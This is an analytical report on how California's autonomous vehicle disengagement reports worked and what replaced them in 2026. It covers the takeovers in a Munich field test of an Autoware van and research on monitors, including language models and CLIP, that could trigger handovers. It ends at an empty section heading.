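Under rules dating from 2014, companies with a California testing permit had to report each year how far their cars drove in automated mode and how often they disengaged. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, defines a disengagement as a deactivation that occurred when the technology detected a failure or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. In a driverless car, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

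Companies used the California DMV's form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement*, to record the date, vehicle and type of road for each event, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated it. Under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.50*, they also had to describe the cause in plain language, with enough detail for a non-technical reader. None of these entries required a time to collision or a confidence score, so a reader could learn that a driver had taken over near roadworks but not how close any trigger had come to firing.

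The reports left out tests on private roads, in other states, in simulation and of any system below Level 3. Tesla, for example, logged no automated test miles in California in 2025, for the sixth year in a row, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026). Because Tesla's FSD is a driver assistance system, takeovers by people using it do not appear in the state's records.

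California's own authorities describe the old duty to report disengagements differently. The Assembly's definition covers detected failures and takeovers required for safety, while the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Two companies with identical cars could have reported very different numbers, depending on which reading they followed.

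### The last full year of reports

Test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). About 4.2 million of those miles, nearly half, were driverless, with no test driver who could take over. Driverless miles totaled 552,895 the year before, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025).

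The DMV's announcement does not give the total number of disengagements or the share that drivers initiated. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, published by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives figures for three companies, taken from the DMV's data. These figures do not separate driver-initiated from system-initiated disengagements either.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
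|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Consumer Watchdog used the figures to argue that Nuro's technology was unproven, but the DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. Lin, Guo and colleagues explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that a disengagement rate reflects the test conditions as well as the system. Developers choose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies. A company that sends its test drivers to unfamiliar streets will record more takeovers than one that repeats an easy route, even if both use the same software.

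Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, or its tests may have become harder as it prepared a new robotaxi with Uber and Lucid. The reports do not contain enough information to tell these explanations apart.

Waymo's record is even harder to read as a measure of progress, because its cars drove fewer miles per disengagement in 2025 than in 2020. In early 2019, Waymo reported that its miles per disengagement had risen from 5,600 to 11,000, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). The figure for 2019 was 13,219 (Claims Journal, 2020). For 2020, *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles, or one every 29,945 miles.

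A likely reason is that Waymo's most reliable driving was no longer counted. Companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's driving at 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, many times its test mileage. Once a company trusts its cars on certain streets, it can run them there commercially and keep testing where they still need help. Its published disengagement rate may then stay flat or get worse while its cars improve.

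### Takeovers as a trace of missed triggers

When a trigger fails to fire, the car issues no takeover request, but a test driver may notice the problem and take over, which leaves an entry in the disengagement records. These driver-initiated disengagements are the best public evidence of missed triggers, because each records a moment when a person saw a reason to step in before the car issued a request. System-initiated disengagements show only that a trigger fired, not whether a takeover was necessary.

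Drivers began more than 80% of the disengagements in California's reports for 2014 to 2019, according to an analysis described in *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023), by the German vehicle inspection company DEKRA. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* cites a similar figure, which may come from the same research, so the two should not count as independent findings.

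About 75% of the disengagements had system-related causes, such as errors in perception, control or localisation, which is how the car works out its own position. If both percentages refer to the same events, the overlap must be at least

80% + 75% − 100% = 55%

In at least 55% of all disengagements, the system had a problem and the driver initiated the takeover, so nervous drivers alone can't explain these cases. But some of them may not have been missed triggers, because the system might have requested a takeover a second later.

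Over the same years, system-initiated disengagements became rarer as companies drove more miles, while driver-initiated ones increased slightly. DEKRA's traffic psychologist Thomas Wagner suggests that drivers had lost some confidence in the cars or learned more about the cars' limits. Companies may also have changed their triggers. If a system requests fewer takeovers, its drivers have to catch more problems themselves.

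U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) used a language model to sort testers' descriptions of disengagements, written for the DMV, by cause. The five leading causes were wrong predictions of what other road users would do, inaccurate object detection, planning problems, map discrepancies and hardware faults. Predicting what other road users will do often depends on context, since a car waiting to turn and a parked car may be stopped in the same place.

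Baş Kaman and Yücel (2025) summarise two earlier analyses. Banerjee and colleagues used language software to process 5,324 reports from 2014 to 2017 and concluded that even Waymo's cars needed constant vigilance from their drivers. Khattak and colleagues examined 1,758 disengagements from 2014 to 2018 and found strong links with crashes. DEKRA, however, describes a University of Virginia paper on 770 disengagements and 124 crashes, which found that taking over does not in itself generally lead to a crash. Both findings can be true, because a difficult situation can cause both a takeover and a crash without the takeover causing the crash.

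The Munich study, *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous Driving System* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026), also reviews research on California. Reported rates range from 0.0002 to 3 disengagements per mile, a 15,000-fold difference. The study cites Skokan and Mareček (2025) for the criticism that California's definition of a disengagement is ambiguous. Lee, Nguyen Long and Choi (2025) divide the causes into technological, environmental and human factors. One event can involve all three, for example when low sun hides a cyclist from the camera and an anxious driver brakes early.

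### Why the rate can mislead

A test driver's job is to prevent crashes, so a good one takes over before it is clear whether the car would have handled the situation. This inflates the number of apparent misses. If the public judges companies by miles per disengagement, the companies have an incentive to tell their drivers to wait longer, which would improve the figure but make the tests more dangerous.

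If a company writes only that the system failed to detect an object, readers can't tell whether the object was a child or a plastic bag. This lack of detail also limits any model that researchers train on past disengagements.

The count also gives every event the same weight. The Assembly's paper describes an October 2021 crash in which a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. A diagnostic check may have flagged a harmless rounding difference as an error in the vehicle's position. The automated driving system shut down, and the vehicle crashed within 2.5 seconds. A simple count would treat this false trigger and dangerous response the same as a handover at a red light.

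Changing the threshold can also move the rate in the wrong direction. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company's cars meet 100 situations they can't handle in 100,000 test miles, and the drivers catch every one that the system misses. If the company then raises the confidence its system needs to keep driving, the system can also hand over in situations it could have handled, which raises the disengagement rate even though the cars are no less capable.

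| Per 100,000 miles | Old threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Needed takeovers that the system requests | 20 | 60 |
| Needed takeovers that the driver begins | 80 | 40 |
| Needless requests by the system | 10 | 200 |
| All disengagements | 110 | 300 |
| Miles per disengagement | 909 | 333 |

The number of missed triggers has halved, but the published disengagement rate looks almost three times worse. The share of disengagements that drivers begin has fallen from 73% to 13%, mostly because of needless takeover requests. To see the improvement, a reader would need the number of necessary driver takeovers per mile, which requires someone to judge which takeovers were necessary.

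### What changed in April 2026

California abolished disengagement reports in rules adopted on 28 April 2026. The California DMV explained that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Some commenters on the draft rules had asked for a narrower measure that excluded routine deactivations.

Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies that test with a driver must now report each takeover in response to a system failure. A system failure is a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". Companies must report these failures even if their own simulations later predict that nothing would have happened without the takeover.

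The new entries are more precise about time and place. Companies report monthly and give coordinates to four decimal places, which locates an event to within about ten metres. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* has nine categories for causes, such as software, construction or the actions of other road users. But the rule no longer requires companies to state whether the system or the driver began the takeover.

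Companies must also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h). An event counts if the car brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. The report must include the distance to the object, the closing speed, and the type of object the system perceived, which can be "no recognized object". Entries with that label could become a useful public record of false triggers, which the old reports mostly missed because a car can brake for nothing and then drive on without disengaging.

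Driverless cars have a separate category, the immobilisation. The Assembly's paper defines this as a car stopping in an active traffic lane and needing somebody to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. The category also covers commercial services, which the old reports left out. Most of Waymo's long stops during the San Francisco power cut would not qualify, because the cars later drove on by themselves. The entries into closed lanes that led to California's freeway order would not qualify either, because those cars kept moving.

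California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists 26 August 2026 as the start date for monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports from commercial services. Comparisons with earlier years will be difficult because a drop in reported takeovers could come entirely from the narrower definition.

### Thirty takeovers in Munich

The Munich team used a Volkswagen van with cameras and lidar that ran an adapted version of Autoware. Over four days in September 2025, it made 26 trips on a suburban route of up to 9.9 kilometres, with city streets, a rural road, a stretch of highway and 13 traffic lights. A safety driver sat at the wheel, another person monitored the software, and a remote operator could guide the van or take control.

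People took control 30 times in 378 minutes of automated driving, about once every 7.9 kilometres. Waymo's test rate for 2025 works out to once every 31,000 kilometres. The definitions and roads differ, but the gap is large enough to show that the van, a research prototype, is a poor guide to how often a commercial robotaxi needs help. The study is more useful for explaining why takeovers happened, because the researchers could trace each one through the software.

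People initiated all 30 disengagements. Seegert and colleagues counted only takeovers that a person began because, they explain, the system can't detect when it is operating outside its limits. People therefore had to recognise every problem themselves. The absence of system-initiated disengagements results from how the system works and how the takeovers were counted, so it doesn't mean that 30 triggers were tested and failed.

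An expert reviewed the recordings and gave each event a main cause.

| Main cause | Takeovers | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Lost object | 8 | The software stopped detecting something that was still there |
| Misread traffic light | 4 | It read three red lights as green or off and missed one green light |
| Stationary vehicles in the lane | 6 | The van could not decide whether to wait or go around |
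| Hidden vehicle | 2 | Other traffic hid a vehicle until it was too late to react properly |
| Lost connection to the vehicle's controls | 3 | Two of these happened while the van was steering |
| Position error | 1 | The van's estimated position drifted by about 2 metres on the highway |
| Unnecessary intervention | 6 | The van was driving safely and legally |

The expert also sorted the events by severity. In a critical safety failure, an accident was highly probable without the takeover. In a precautionary case, the van was driving incorrectly but would probably have recovered. The other classes were traffic violations without immediate danger, deadlocks in which the van had stopped safely but could not continue, and false positives in which the driver did not need to intervene.

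The misread red lights were traffic violations. The missed green light, the stationary vehicles and one lost connection caused deadlocks, and the six unnecessary interventions were false positives. The remaining 13 events included the most dangerous ones. When the connection failed during steering, the van nearly hit the edge of the road. Takeovers were more common at low speeds, which fits the number involving traffic lights and stationary objects.

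### Lost objects and misread lights

In one of the eight lost-object cases, the software stopped detecting a bus directly ahead, and the planner accelerated into the space the bus still occupied. A confidence threshold on the current list of objects could not have helped, because the bus was no longer on the list.

The software had already detected the bus, and a bus tracked for several seconds can't leave the lane in a fraction of a second. If the detector's score for the bus had been falling, a threshold on that trend could have slowed the van before the bus disappeared from the list of detected objects. A rule could also have kept the bus in memory for a few seconds and stopped the van from accelerating. The object detector used only lidar, so the software could also have checked its detections against the camera images. None of these remedies requires software that understands the traffic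 situation. They would cause some needless braking when an object had really gone or had never existed, and the study does not measure how often.

A high success rate at traffic lights can still be inadequate. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement, but four failures in 26 trips is about one takeover every six or seven trips. At the same rate per light, a taxi that passed 100 lights a day would need someone to step in more than once a day. With only four failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3% of lights.

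The 98.7% may also overstate how well the software reads lights, because it measures lights passed without a takeover. If the van misread a light while waiting behind another car, the error might have had no effect and would not have counted.

Seegert and colleagues estimate that the software misread fewer than 1% of individual camera frames, but a few wrong frames in a row were enough to cause a failure. This is a promising case for better confidence scores, because the developers trained the model specifically to tell red from green. If its score dropped in the wrong frames, or its answer switched between colours, the van could have slowed down and waited for more frames. The study does not report those scores. If they stayed high when the model was wrong, a threshold would have missed the errors.

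### Stationary and hidden vehicles

The six deadlocks behind stationary vehicles are real examples of the difficulty of telling a queue from a parked car. Autoware has a module for steering around obstacles at the edge of a lane, but it can't reliably decide whether to pass a vehicle standing in the lane. The van therefore stayed behind these vehicles even when they were parked.

Better detection would not have helped, since the software had already found the vehicles. Seegert and colleagues suggest using hazard lights, brake lights, delivery markings and people near the vehicle as clues. They think hand-written rules for combining these clues would become very complex, and favour models that can reason more broadly about a scene. Their six cases support the diagnosis, but they did not test such a model, so the study can't show that one would have made the right choice.

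A remote operator resolved five of the deadlocks in the study, and a much simpler trigger, such as a standstill timer, could at least have alerted the operator. False alarms would do little harm as long as operators had time to answer them. The van would need scene context to continue without help or to avoid unnecessary requests.

The hidden vehicles were more dangerous. In one case, the van was turning left across oncoming traffic, and a bus hid an approaching vehicle that had right of way. The van detected the vehicle too late to brake enough, and the safety driver intervened. The perception software had detected every visible object, so its confidence in those detections could have been fully justified.

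The planner lacked caution about the space behind the bus. Such caution requires some understanding of the scene, but mostly of its geometry. Software can calculate which part of the road a bus is blocking from view and move the car forward slowly until its sensors have a good enough view. Autoware's module for hidden road users considered only pedestrians, and its intersection module could not handle these situations well enough, so the researchers had switched both off.

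### Interventions that the car did not need

Based on the logs, the van would probably have handled six cases without help. Five happened as it approached an object it had detected, and the sixth happened at a stop line.

Seegert and colleagues attribute these interventions to a lack of trust and recommend showing the driver how confident the system is. But the driver's caution was understandable, because the same software lost track of objects in eight other cases, and a driver approaching a stopped car can't safely wait to see whether it will happen again. A screen showing that the software was still tracking the object might have reassured the driver. A confidence figure would be less useful if it stayed high until just before the software lost the object.

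These cases also suggest roughly how many of the takeovers in California's records may have been unnecessary. One in five of the Munich takeovers was, and it took an expert with access to the logs to establish that. The share in California could be higher or lower, since the companies there use different software and give their drivers different instructions.

### Which trigger might have helped

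This report's author sorted the cases below by the kind of trigger that might have caught them, judging from the descriptions by Seegert and colleagues, who did not sort them this way.

| What might have helped | Cases | Takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| A better confidence score | Lost objects, misread traffic lights | 12 |
| Scene context | Stationary vehicles, hidden vehicles | 8 |
| Neither | Lost connections, position error, unnecessary interventions | 10 |

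The count of 12 in the first row is an upper limit. If the detector's scores gave no sign that it was about to lose an object, only the four traffic lights would remain, and the other eight would need memory or a second sensor. The count of eight in the second row could also fall, because geometry may be enough for the two hidden vehicles.

The cases in the last row need different remedies. A health check can detect a lost connection immediately, but a warning is little use to a driver whose van has just stopped steering in a bend, so the van needs a backup connection. To detect the position error, the van could compare its estimated position with the lane markings it detects. The unnecessary interventions did not need a trigger.

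This van had more problems with ordinary perception errors than with missing context. The perception errors may also have been more dangerous, since the van stood safely during the deadlocks but accelerated after losing track of a bus. A developer with similar software would be right to fix object tracking first. The balance may be different for a mature robotaxi, because its developers have already removed many of the simpler errors.

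Thirty takeovers are too few to settle these proportions. Even if the takeovers were independent, the van's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 5.5 kilometres to one every 12. They were probably not independent, because the van kept returning to the same places. All six deadlocks occurred on the final part of the route, perhaps behind some of the same parked cars. Without those six deadlocks, planning problems would fall from 27% of takeovers to 8%. Seegert and colleagues found that their proportions roughly matched wider field-test results, including those of Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), but a close comparison is difficult because the companies keep their software secret.

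The researchers acknowledge that their severity classes are subjective, and they did not use the drivers' own explanations. They also excluded two rides because they knew the lidar-based object detection was not working. This makes sense in a study of the software's normal performance, but it leaves out a fault that a good health check ought to catch.

The 30 cases also show what California's new rule may leave out. The lost connections and the position error would clearly count as system failures, and most of the perception errors probably would too. The six unnecessary interventions would not, which is what the DMV intended. The deadlocks are less clear. A company could report them on the grounds that the system's performance was "inhibited", or omit them on the grounds that the planner worked as designed and nothing malfunctioned. They would not count as immobilisations either, since that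 category covers only driverless cars. If companies choose the narrower reading, the new reports will omit cases in which a working system misinterpreted the traffic situation.

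## Monitors that interpret the scene

Seegert and colleagues thought that a model that can reason about a whole scene might have resolved the deadlocks in Munich, but they did not test one. Other researchers have tested such models as monitors, mostly in simulators. An older approach works only with numbers and trains the monitor on past failures. Its results are a baseline for the newer monitors.

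### Predicting failure from past failures

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one neural network to drive and another to predict when the first would make mistakes. Four times a second, the driving network used a front camera and the car's recent speed and steering to predict what a human driver would do. The researchers split about 150,000 recorded sequences from Swiss roads into thirds. They trained the driving network on one third and the failure predictor on another, because a network makes unusually few mistakes on examples it has already seen. They tested both on the last third.

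They counted a failure if the network's speed or steering differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount at any time in the next two seconds. The loosest limits were 5 km/h and 10 degrees of steering-wheel angle. With those limits, letting a person drive the riskiest tenth of the time was 52.5% safer than handing over a tenth of the time at regular intervals. Hecker and colleagues don't spell out how they measured safety, but their figures fit a measure based on how many failures remain. Regular handovers would leave 90% of the failures, so the predictor would leave

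0.90 / 1.525 ≈ 59%

On that reading, the predictor found 41% of the failures in a tenth of the driving. It clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout, which handed over when the driving network was most uncertain. Advani and colleagues got a similar result with lane maps, where a monitor trained on past errors beat one that measured novelty.

However, these failures were only disagreements with a human driver. If the driver turned left and the network went straight, that counted as a failure even if both choices were safe. The network had no route information, which partly explains why it failed most at intersections. Two seconds' notice is also less than the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds.

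From 2020, Kuhn and colleagues at BMW worked on predictors that learn from past disengagements. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works backwards from a disengagement to find its cause, using records of 2,843 robotaxi disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou. For each road user near the car, a model trained on the driving software's past experience generates 1,000 positions where that road user might be one second later. The method then estimates how probable the actual position was. If the probability is below 0.01%, the road user has done something that hardly ever occurred in the software's past experience.

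The method marks the start of the cause at the first moment when someone does something unexpected. In one example, a pedestrian sped up when past experience suggested they would give way. In another, the method ignored a row of parked cars and identified the one vehicle that cut in. If nobody did anything unexpected, the method treats the takeover as one the driving software did not cause.

Zhou and colleagues tested this last step on 2,400 frames of normal driving, which stood in for needless takeovers. The method correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them, and in 99.7% when it ignored road users more than 20 metres away. For real causes, they give examples but no detection rate.

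They then rebuilt 200 cases in CARLA, a driving simulator. In half of them a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road, and in the other half a vehicle cut in. They retrained the driving software on fewer than 5% of these cases, varying what the road user did after the unexpected behaviour began. In tests on similar cases, the retrained software collided in 0% of the crossings and 6% of the cut-ins. Software trained just on replays of the recordings collided in 45% of the crossings and 42% of the cut-ins. Starting the training scenes at the moment of takeover gave almost no improvement, because the driving software had usually made its mistake before then. A trigger that fires only when a driver would have grabbed the wheel therefore probably also fires too late.

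Zhou and colleagues use their method to retrain software, and did not test it as a live trigger or report its running time. At two checks a second, even the lower error rate would produce about 21 false alarms an hour. The method would also miss the Munich deadlocks, because a parked car that stays parked does nothing unexpected. In another test, the perception software overlooked rubbish on the road, and the method detected no unexpected behaviour in 94.7% of frames. That result was correct for sorting takeovers, but a live trigger would not have fired as the car drove into the rubbish.

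### Describing the scene in words

Elhafsi and colleagues used a language model to look for hazards that arise from a combination of objects, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. An object detector turns the camera image into a list of phrases, such as "a cyclist on the sidewalk". The list goes into a prompt with four questions about each object: whether it is common on the road, whether it can influence the car, whether the car can drive safely near it, and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The language model answers the questions and labels the scene normal or anomalous.

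The researchers tested the monitor on 69 simulated drives with 50 anomalies in total. Besides the trucks and billboards, these included an elephant, a boat and other strange objects in the next lane. The language model caught 92% of the anomalies. The two numerical monitors, which measured the detector's uncertainty and how much the image differed from ordinary scenes, caught 30% and 48%.

The language model also raised false alarms in 22% of the checks with nothing unusual in view. On ordinary drives past working traffic lights, the rate was 46%, or almost one false alarm every second, because the monitor checked the scene twice a second.

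The scoring was also generous. An anomaly counted as caught if any check raised an alarm while it was in view, whereas false alarms counted check by check. On the drives with trucks, the false-alarm rate was 20%. If a truck stayed in view for ten checks, a monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would catch it with a probability of

1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The language model caught 84% of the trucks, so this result alone is weak evidence that it understood them.

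A second run, in which the simulator supplied correct descriptions of the objects, provides better evidence. The language model caught all 50 anomalies, and its false-alarm rate on the truck drives fell to 6%. Random alarms at that rate would catch only about 46% of trucks over ten checks, so the model could evidently tell a truck carrying traffic lights from an ordinary scene when the description was correct.

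In the first run, the detector often described the scene incorrectly. It sometimes reported objects that weren't there, and it described a real stop sign as an image on a billboard when the scene had no billboard. Elhafsi and colleagues suspect that the simulator's lighting made the background look flat. A language model that receives only the text cannot check the detector's description against the image.

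The model also made mistakes. It flagged a roadside building because it might block the car's view, although it accepted similar buildings in other scenes. It passed a stop sign on a billboard as normal, on the grounds that an automated car should be able to recognise and obey stop signs. Both verdicts flipped when the researchers reordered the objects. The model's explanations also tended to copy the examples in the prompt, so a sensible-sounding reason was not good evidence that it had analysed the scene.

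The language model was poor at finding ordinary perception errors. It detected 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while the uncertainty monitor detected 80%, though both had false-alarm rates above 40%. The language model would have had nothing to flag when the van in Munich lost track of a bus. A car would need both kinds of monitor and would have false alarms from each.

A further experiment used a robot arm, controlled by a single trained network, that had to put coloured blocks into bowls. The researchers added an object that looked like a block or a bowl, and the language model flagged it in 216 of 250 trials. The flags largely matched human judgement but did not predict failure. The arm failed in 52% of the flagged trials and 68% of the unflagged trials. Developers who train a single network to drive may have the same problem, because the network may not fail in the scenes that look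 confusing to a person.

### Planning for a slow answer

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average to reason through a scene step by step, and GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 262 metres while GPT-4 finished and 43 metres while GPT-3.5 did.

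Their system, AESOP, therefore sends only suspicious scenes to the slow model. A fast check turns the description of each scene into an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares the embedding with a store of embeddings from ordinary operation:

anomaly score = −(highest similarity to any stored scene)

The score is the negative of the cosine similarity between two embeddings, so a scene identical to a stored one scores −1, and less familiar scenes score higher. The developers set the threshold so that 95% of the ordinary scenes score below it. If a new scene scores above it, the slow model decides whether to carry on or choose one of several prepared fallbacks.

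The planner keeps those fallbacks available while it waits. It calculates a path to each safe place and makes the paths identical for as long as the slow model may take to answer. The vehicle can follow this shared part and still reach any of the safe places, though it usually slows down as a result. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle will reach the place the slow model chooses if a safe path existed at the start and the answer arrives in time, but their proof does not cover whether the model chooses well.

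The researchers tested this planner on a drone rather than a car. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing place that the language model chose. A planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a path only after finding danger succeeded in 15%. The simulation gave the language model 1.5 seconds to answer, half of GPT-3.5's measured average. When other drones occupied its target, a real drone landed correctly on another site or hovered. A car on a motorway has no equally safe way to wait.

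For cars, Sinha and colleagues tested only anomaly detection, using simulated scenes built by Elhafsi's team. With embeddings from Mistral, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, the fast check caught 95% of the anomalies with a 5% false-alarm rate, but each embedding took 0.32 seconds. The system reached real-time speed only with MPNet, a much smaller model that caught 69% of the anomalies. MPNet took 0.03 seconds per embedding, and together with the object detector it could check about 19 scenes a second. Both detection results relied on correct object lists from the simulator.

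At 19 checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about one false alarm every second. Successive camera images are very similar, so the alarms would come in clusters. Even so, a twentieth of ordinary driving would set off the slow model, and each time the car would have to wait at least a few seconds for an answer. To bring false alarms down to one an hour, the check would have to be wrong less than once in 67,000 scenes.

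### Comparing pictures

A monitor can avoid errors in the object list by making an embedding directly from the camera image. Sinha and colleagues tested this with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Their monitor caught 86% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms. When the stored scenes came only from routes without anomalies, making the test routes new to the monitor, false alarms rose to 57%. CLIP embeddings reflect a scene's appearance as well as its meaning, and the monitor flagged unfamiliar surroundings as anomalies. A robotaxi company would have to collect new ordinary scenes in every city, and perhaps again when the season changed.

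In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) tried to locate anomalies within an image. One version of their monitor divides each image into 256 patches and compares their embeddings with those of patches from ordinary drives. It flagged 36% of the images with anomalies and 36% of those without, so overall its alarms did not distinguish between the two. Another version first outlines each object and averages the embeddings of the patches inside it. After the researchers filtered out small isolated patches, this version caught 44% of anomalous images with a false-alarm rate of 17%. The table compares these results with others on the same family of simulated scenes.

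| Monitor | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a detector's object list (2023) | 92% | 22% | Two checks a second |
| MPNet embeddings with a correct object list (2024) | 69% | 5% | 0.03 s |
| Mistral embeddings with a correct object list (2024) | 95% | 5% | 0.32 s |
| CLIP image embeddings, familiar routes (2024) | 86% | 5% | Not given |
| CLIP image embeddings, new routes (2024) | 99% | 57% | Not given |
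| GPT-4V with images, reasoning step by step (2024) | 89% | 10% | Not given |
| Object embeddings with filtering (2025) | 44% | 17% | Not given |
| GPT-4o with images (2025) | 33% | 3% | Not given |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the prompts differed and the 2025 study scored every image separately, which is much harder than raising one alarm while an anomaly is in view. Still, the gap between GPT-4V and the later GPT-4o suggests that a good result with one set-up may not carry over to another.

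GPT-4o did well with strange objects, catching 62% of them, but it caught only 12% of the stop signs on billboards. In one case it described the sign as a useful safety reminder. It flagged one truck because the vehicle was badly aligned, not because of the traffic lights on it. That would count as a success in the table, but the explanation would not help a planner identify which signal to ignore.

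The object-based monitor did better on the trucks, catching 54%, but it caught only 17% of the billboards. Ronecker and colleagues found that different kinds of anomaly had different ranges of scores, so the best threshold for trucks was not the best for billboards. Lowering the threshold to catch more billboards would also cause more false alarms from unusual buildings and vegetation.

Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, tested a simpler monitor on real dashcam videos. It uses CLIP to score how closely each image matches a phrase for a hazard and a phrase for normal driving, and raises an alarm if the difference between the two scores exceeds a threshold. Because it doesn't rely on a list of objects, it can react to a hazard nobody named in advance. The test used about 200 videos with hazards and roughly as much ordinary footage.

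The monitor best balanced catching hazards against avoiding false alarms when it required two matches, one with a general phrase about hazards and another with a specific type such as animals or roadworks. It then raised an alarm in 92% of the hazard videos and stayed silent in 70% of the ordinary ones. Without the double check, it stayed silent in only 34% of the ordinary videos. These results are useful for a first screening of real scenes, but they are probably somewhat optimistic because the researchers appear to have tuned the thresholds on the same videos.

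An alarm anywhere in a video counted towards the 92%, even if it came at the wrong moment. Greer and colleagues also measured how much the alarms overlapped with the hazard, dividing the time when both were present by the time when either was. The overlap was 67% for poor visibility, 38% for construction zones and less than 4% for emergency scenes. The monitor did best on fog and smoke, which simpler image measurements can also detect, and worst on scenes where drivers most need to work out what other people are doing.

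CLIP processes one image at a time, so flashing lights, such as those on a school bus, can appear to be off if the image is taken between flashes. Using several images in a row would help, but the result would take longer.

Small changes in wording also affected the score. For construction zones, the best pair of phrases was "road work ahead" and "a road with nothing unusual". When the researchers replaced them with "construction zone" and "a clear lane with no hazard", which a person would take to mean nearly the same thing, the overall score fell from 0.564 to 0.305, where 1 is perfect. A developer who relies on such a monitor therefore has to test the exact wording and keep it fixed.

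### When language makes driving worse

Greer and colleagues tried to give a network that plans a path from camera images more information about the scene by adding CLIP embeddings, and similar ones from an image model called DINOv2. The planned path became less accurate. Its average distance from the path actually driven rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres over three seconds, and from 3.35 to 4.34 metres over five.

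The new paths also scored lower on a measure of agreement with paths rated by human experts, including in construction zones and around special vehicles. Greer and colleagues suggest that an embedding of the whole scene captures what kind of scene it is but loses the exact positions a planner needs. For example, the phrase "road work ahead" can justify slowing down, but it doesn't indicate which side of the cones to drive on. Their result counts against this particular way of combining scene embeddings with a planner, and they did not test embeddings of individual objects.

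In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a language-based planner instructions that a passenger might say, such as a request to stop before a crosswalk. The instructions prevented a few extreme errors in which the planned path left the road. When the researchers excluded the scenes with the worst errors, the average instruction made the path slightly less accurate, while the best instruction for each scene made it 5% more accurate. People had written the instructions after seeing what the human driver did, so a monitor would have to produce equally good ones without knowing the outcome.

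Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, studied when language helps a driving model. They used SimLingo, which normally writes a short text about the scene before choosing each action but can also skip the text. They ran it repeatedly on 220 simulated routes, with and without the text. Writing the text helped on 14.5% of the routes, hurt on 23.6%, and made no clear difference on the rest.

The researchers then trained a small network, called a gate, to decide in each frame whether the driving model should write text. The gate takes as input the model's internal numbers just before the text would begin. They trained it on about 400 other routes for which they knew whether writing had raised the success rate. They compared the gate with simple rules, such as writing whenever the speed exceeds a limit.

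| When the model writes | Routes completed successfully | Frames with text |
|---|---|---|
| In every frame | 67.3% | 100% |
| Never | 69.6% | 0% |
| Speed rule, two settings | 71.0% and 71.8% | 56% and 30% |
| Acceleration rule | 70.1% | 49% |
| Steering rule | 70.7% | 8% |
| At random, three settings | 67.4% to 71.0% | 20% to 80% |
| When the learned gate chooses | 76.2% | 21% |

The rules did little better than random choice. A car's speed, acceleration and steering describe its own movement, and are apparently poor indicators of whether the scene needs more thought. A rule based on route complexity did no better, scoring at most 71.4%. The model's internal numbers combine the camera's view with the car's situation, and a trained gate could extract a useful signal from them.

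This is encouraging for handover triggers, because deciding whether to write resembles deciding whether to ask for help. But Ling and colleagues did not test handovers. Their gate chooses between two ways for the same model to drive, and both may fail. A handover gate would have to learn from cases where a person's help improved the outcome, which are harder to collect than repeated simulator runs.

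The gate might also need retraining with every major software update. When the researchers put a gate trained on another driving model into SimLingo, the success rate was 71.6%, hardly better than with the simple rules. On a separate test with rare situations such as blocked roads and animals crossing, the matched gate raised success only from 55% to 59%.

Skipping the text reduced the average time per frame from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds. The slowest frames did not get faster, because the model still writes its text in scenes where the gate triggers it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 19 metres in 1.40 seconds. A safety engineer has to plan for the slow frames, since they are supposed to be the ones where interpretation matters.

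### From a verdict to a decision

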